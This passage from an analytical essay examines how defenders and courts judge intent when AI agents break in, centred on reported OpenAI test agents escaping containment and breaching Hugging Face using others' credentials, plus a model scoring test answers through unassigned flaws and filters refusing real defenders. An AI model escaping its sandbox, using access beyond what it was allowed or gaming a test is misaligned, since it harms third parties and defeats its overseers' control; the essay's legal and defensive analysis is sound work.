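- **Accident.** The company checks the connection, isolates the test and monitors it, and the agent still escapes through a flaw that nobody knew about.

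A careless deployment can be reckless or negligent. A true accident is neither, since the operator took reasonable precautions.

OpenAI's case is hard to classify because its agents escaped through previously unknown flaws, which suggests an accident, but the company had warnings in late May, when agents reached the internet, and again in June. The people who restarted the tests in July were arguably reckless if they understood those warnings, and negligent if they didn't but should have. OpenAI's own account is more consistent with negligence. When knowledge is spread over several teams, it is harder to establish what a company knew than what one person knew.

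### What a defender has to decide

| Decision, roughly in order | How much intent matters |
|---|---|
| Cut the intruder off | Hardly at all |
| Close the flaw and replace stolen passwords | Hardly at all |
| Prepare for the intruder's return | A great deal |
| Judge what will happen to stolen data | A great deal |
| Choose whom to call | A great deal |
| Retaliate (for a government) | It can settle the question |
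| Seek punishment or better engineering | It can settle the question |

Hugging Face took the steps in the top two rows without knowing who the intruder was. It says it closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and advised users to replace theirs. These steps would have been right even if it had known about the test, since criminals can use what a careless agent leaves behind.

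Intent affects how likely an intruder is to return. A spy whom defenders have thrown out may come back by another route and hide better, while a responsible operator stops its agents as soon as it learns what they are doing. But the operator may take time to find out. OpenAI stopped the test six days after Hugging Face cut the agents off, and until then a careless intruder was about as likely to come back as a determined one.

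Criminals sell stolen data or threaten to publish it, but a careless operator has no reason to do either and can tell the victim exactly what its agents took. Some of the data may still leak, as when OpenAI's agents copied private files into a public dataset.

Hugging Face called the police and outside forensic specialists, which was sensible given what it knew at the time. Once it knew more, it could negotiate with OpenAI and ask for things that no victim could ask of a ransomware gang. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and asked them to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence.

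In the meantime, people interpreted the break-in as an attack. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented it as a shift from AI-assisted hacking to hacking led by AI. Hugging Face's notice mentioned "decoy activity", which implies that somebody was trying to deceive its investigators, but some of that activity may have been failed attempts by agents to do something else. Hugging Face did notice that the intruder's software seemed to be based on a security research tool, but this clue was ambiguous because criminals use such tools too.

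A mistake about intent would be most dangerous between governments. Schneier on Security predicts that there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Under international law, a government may take countermeasures against another state only for a wrongful act by that state. A private laboratory's runaway test isn't obviously a wrongful act by the state, unless its government knew about the test and let it continue. A government needs much better evidence than a security team does, because retaliating against the wrong country can't be undone, while containing an intruder who turns out to be harmless only wastes some work.

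Intent also determines which remedies can work. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) point out that requiring a person to approve an agent's actions prevents accidents but not crimes, because a criminal will approve the attack. Arrests and sanctions may deter a gang, but they don't help when the cause is an internet connection that nobody knew about.

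### A noisy intruder who asks for nothing

A defender can estimate intent from behaviour, but less reliably than it may seem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of intrusions by agents are careless and 90 percent are malicious. The agent is noisy and never sends a demand in 80 percent of the careless intrusions, but in only 10 percent of the malicious ones, because most malicious agents hide or ask for money. A noisy intrusion with no demand is then still slightly more likely to be malicious (9 percent of all intrusions) than careless (8 percent).

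Out of 1,000 intrusions, 100 are careless, and 80 of those are noisy and make no demand. Of the 900 malicious intrusions, 90 are also noisy and make no demand. Of the 170 intrusions that show this behaviour, 80 are therefore careless, so a defender who sees it can raise the estimated chance of carelessness from 10 percent to 47 percent.

If malicious agents become noisy too, as they did in the autumn attacks, and half of them fit the description, there are 450 malicious cases alongside the same 80 careless ones. The chance that an agent fitting the description is careless is then only 15 percent. The clue loses most of its value because malicious agents have changed their behaviour, even though careless agents haven't.

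The calculation is easier to extend in terms of odds:

odds of carelessness after a clue = odds before × (share of careless cases with the clue ÷ share of malicious cases with it).

Suppose the intruder also took only files about a security test and ignored everything that would sell, which happens in 50 percent of careless cases and 1 percent of malicious ones. This clue multiplies the odds of carelessness by 50. If it is independent of the noise, the chance of carelessness rises from 47 to 98 percent, or from 15 to 90 percent if criminals are noisy. The clue remains useful because a thief who wants to look like a runaway test has to leave the valuable data behind.

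Even 90 percent confidence that an intrusion was careless may not be enough to change what the defender does. If watching the network around the clock for a month costs $50,000, and a malicious intruder who returns unobserved would do $1 million of damage on average, the watch is worth paying for whenever the chance of malice is above 5 percent. The defender could skip it at 98 percent confidence that the intrusion was careless, but should still pay for it at 90 percent.

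### Hacking laws and intent

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), generally covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. One of its provisions grades offences by the intruder's attitude to the damage.

| What prosecutors must prove about the act | What they must prove about the damage | Maximum prison term for a first offence |
|---|---|---|
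| Knowingly sent harmful code or commands | Intended it | 10 years |
| Intentionally accessed the computer | Caused it recklessly | 5 years |
| Intentionally accessed the computer | Caused it in any way | 1 year |

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that the recklessness rule could apply to a company that switches off safeguards and runs a capable attacking model with some connection to the outside. But recklessness is enough only for the damage. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the access was intentional, and OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside the test.

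The three lawyers also cite the Morris worm case, in which an appeals court upheld Robert Morris's conviction in 1991 even though his program had spread without further direction from him. The court decided that prosecutors had to prove that Morris meant to get into other people's computers, but not that he meant to damage them. Morris had deliberately released his program onto a network of other people's computers. His case differs from OpenAI's in that respect, which partly answers Schneier's question about why prosecutors treated the two differently.

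Ignorance doesn't always protect a company from liability. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) explains that US courts treat wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding facts that would reveal a crime, as knowledge. The law firm expects an easy case against a user who orders a hack, and a hard one against an operator whose agent does something nobody could have anticipated. The case against a user who gives a vague order to an agent with strong hacking skills falls in between, and depends heavily on how foreseeable the hack was. Ignored warnings and disabled safeguards would make it easier to prove knowledge, and OpenAI's case involves both.

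*Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* adds that researchers, some of them from OpenAI, had published a paper about the same test in May. GPT-5.5 captured 210 of the test's hidden answers, but 90 of them didn't count because the model got in through a flaw other than the assigned one. This made it foreseeable that agents would stray from the intended method. It is weaker evidence that they would break into another company. The internet access in late May was a much clearer warning of that.

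Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI agent shopped on Amazon for its users. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a federal appeals court found on 4 August 2026 that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, with the agent's help, and that Perplexity probably had not. ZwillGen notes that the court didn't regard an agent as a person under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), so a court following this ruling could not attribute intent to the agent itself.

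The decision helps developers whose customers direct the agents, but it would help OpenAI less. In July, OpenAI had both built the agents and set them to work, so no customer could take the blame. The judges also left open the possibility of a different outcome if an agent has more autonomy or the company's own servers contact the target. They were ruling on a preliminary order, not on the final merits.

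California's computer-crime law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a system or causes someone else to access it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI under that law on 29 September, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the suit also relies on a state law, in force since January, that bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

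The January law removes an excuse, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. That is presumably why the complaint alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit on 16 November. He blames the break-in on a lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

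British law may have a wider gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990, long before anyone imagined such agents. It says the incident raises the question of whether negligently or recklessly releasing a harmful system should be a crime.

### Suing without proving intent

Victims can sue for negligence without showing that anyone intended the harm. Legal experts told the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* that such claims would require proof that a laboratory failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm, and that this will become easier to argue as incidents grow more common.

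US courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. If a precaution costs *B* and lowers the chance of a loss *L* from *p*₀ to *p*₁, leaving it out is negligent when

*B* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*.

Suppose that monitoring a series of tests costs $100,000 and reduces the chance of a $5 million break-in from 5 percent to 1 percent. The monitoring prevents $200,000 of expected harm, twice its cost, so a company that skips it is negligent. Each new incident raises a sensible estimate of *p*₀, the chance of a break-in without the precaution, so companies must take more precautions to avoid being negligent.

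Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to weaken safeguards, along with the risks they considered and who approved it. Such a record can be a good defence against a charge of recklessness. It can also support the charge, because a memo that describes a risk proves that the company knew about it. The memo then needs to show that the company did something about the risk.

Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof of carelessness. It fits an agent that a company sells, like Replit's, better than OpenAI's research model, which was never on sale. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates only individuals, mainly for injury, damaged property and the loss of data they don't use for work. It might help someone if an agent deleted their family photographs, but it wouldn't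 help a company such as Hugging Face.

Much of this is untested. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

### Guessing intent from a conversation

AI companies have to judge intent much faster than a court, often before any harm has happened. Guru and colleagues explain that Anthropic's risk score takes clear intent into account. The score combines the user's activity in the chat service, the coding agent and the programming interface with the company's own intelligence about attackers and intelligence from outside sources. On its most capable models, Anthropic automatically blocks some requests, such as those for help developing ransomware. For requests that both attackers and defenders make, it uses a programme that verifies defenders.

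Verification is necessary because the wording of a request often reveals very little about the person making it. Anthropic's Claude helped the GTG-1002 group, whose members posed as security testers. Ten months later, models refused to help Hugging Face's investigators, who were real defenders, and Fortune (2026) reported that these models were also Anthropic's.

A stricter filter stops more attackers but also refuses more defenders. Suppose that 1,000 people ask a model to analyse malicious code, and 20 of them are attackers (the numbers are again invented). A filter that refuses 80 percent of attackers and 10 percent of defenders stops 16 attackers and turns away 98 defenders. A stricter one that refuses 95 percent of attackers and 30 percent of defenders stops three more attackers but turns away 196 more defenders. Stopping more attackers while turning away fewer defenders requires better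 information, such as confirmation from a system's owner that the test has permission.

These judgements also affect what outsiders know about crime. Anthropic classified the 832 accounts in its study as malicious, and no court or independent investigator has checked how many belonged to careless researchers or curious students. Most were probably malicious, since the company chose accounts with detailed evidence, but outsiders can't use the study to estimate what share of misuse is careless.

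### Labels, contacts and notice of tests

Defenders would have to guess less if honest operators made themselves easy to recognise. An agent could carry an identifier, a digitally signed label that names its operator and gives a way to reach them. Agents don't always have one today, and one of Amazon's complaints was that Perplexity's agent didn't identify itself as an AI.

An identifying label works best for agents that behave as planned, because criminals would leave it off or steal somebody else's. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face partly through a stranger's application and other people's credentials, so a label attached to OpenAI's own connections would probably have been lost on the way. A missing label would also mean little until most honest agents carried one.

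Contact points between AI developers and victims are simpler. Willison describes how OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it already had, because the intruder had used them. Both companies have large technical staffs, yet they found the answer almost by chance. If each AI developer had a 24-hour security desk that exchanged addresses and stolen credentials with victims, Hugging Face could have asked every developer on 13 July.

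Developers could also notify a trusted body such as CISA of dangerous tests, including their dates and network addresses. A victim could then ask whether anyone was testing an attacking agent at the time of the attack. The list would have to be confidential, because a criminal who knew the dates could attack on the same days and hope that investigators blamed the test. The list wouldn't have helped those of Anthropic's victims who never noticed an intruder, since they had no reason to ask.

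Incident reports should record intent too. The counts from autumn 2026 don't separate careless cases from malicious ones, so a rise could come from more crime, more badly run tests, or both. A useful form would have separate boxes for what the operator wanted, what the operator told the agent and what the agent did, each with the evidence and an option for "unknown". It would also have to allow corrections, because anyone filling it in from Hugging Face's notice of 16 July would have recorded a malicious attack and had to change the entry five days later.

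### Careless and malicious employees

Employers have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because employees also cause harm from inside, using access they were given. The Ponemon Institute, an American research group, surveys organisations about such incidents. Its *2025 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* attributed 55 percent of them to negligence and mistakes, 25 percent to malicious insiders, and 20 percent to outsiders who got into an employee's account by theft or deception. The average negligent incident cost about $680,000 and the average malicious one about $715,000.

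The small difference in cost is a reason to treat careless and deliberate harm alike at first, and employers largely do. Limited access and good logs protect a company against a clerk who e-mails a file to the wrong person as well as one who sells it. After the incident, employers give the careless clerk training or a safer e-mail program, but they dismiss the thief, who may also be prosecuted.

The result also depends heavily on the starting odds. Among the employees, there were 55 careless incidents for every 25 malicious ones. Multiplying those odds by eight for the noise clue, as in the example above, gives a 95 percent chance of carelessness, compared with 47 percent for the agents. The same behaviour would justify a quiet conversation with an employee but a call to the police about an unknown agent. Nobody knows the real starting odds for agents, which is another reason to record intent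 in incident reports.

The comparison with a clerk has limits. An employer knows who its clerk is and can ask what happened, but an agent's victim may be dealing with a stranger on another continent. A careless operator can also run thousands of copies of the same agent, which can make far more mistakes in a weekend than one clerk could. Surveys of employers are also an imperfect guide, because a clever thief may look careless or escape notice.

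### Would strict liability be enough?

The Ponemon figures also support the strongest critics of focusing on intent. If a careless break-in costs its victim about as much as a malicious one, the law could simply make whoever runs an agent pay for the damage, an approach called strict liability. Axios describes the choice between strict liability and a duty to take reasonable precautions as a core dispute about agents.

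Strict liability has advantages. Victims wouldn't have to find out what was in a company's internal messages, and operators would have to consider the harm that remains after every sensible precaution. In the monitoring example, a company that pays for monitoring still has a 1 percent chance of causing a $5 million break-in, or $50,000 of expected harm. A negligence rule leaves that risk with the possible victims, while strict liability shifts it to the company, which may then decide that some tests aren't worth running.

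But strict liability works only on people a court can find and who can pay. The GTG-1002 group won't compensate anybody, and a thief who expects to keep the profits from most break-ins won't stop because he occasionally has to pay for the damage. Deterring them takes punishment well beyond the value of the damage, and it would be unfair to punish a company that harshly for an honest accident.

It is also hard to decide who should pay without asking what people could have known. Happe and colleagues discuss a theory of "distributed moral responsibility", which by default holds everybody who helped to cause an outcome fully responsible, whatever they intended. They imagine a programmer who builds a testing agent with the best safeguards available. A user then replaces the agent's model with a stronger one that can get round those safeguards. The programmer contributed to the harm, but it seems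 wrong to blame them for something nobody could have anticipated. A strict rule could avoid this by applying only to whoever runs the agent.

Liability of any kind may also discourage disclosure. Anthropic found break-ins that two of its victims hadn't noticed, and told them. A company that had to pay damages for every break-in it found, even if it had been careful, would have a reason not to look. Negligence rules also create this incentive, but it is weaker for a company that has taken care. Lower damages for operators who report promptly, and much higher damages for those who hide what they find, would reduce the problem under either rule.

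There is a good case for making operators pay for break-ins by their own agents without proof of fault, as long as prosecutors still have to prove a guilty mind before anyone goes to prison. Neither rule helps a defender during the break-in, because the security team has to decide that night whether the intruder is likely to come back, and a court may take years to decide on compensation.
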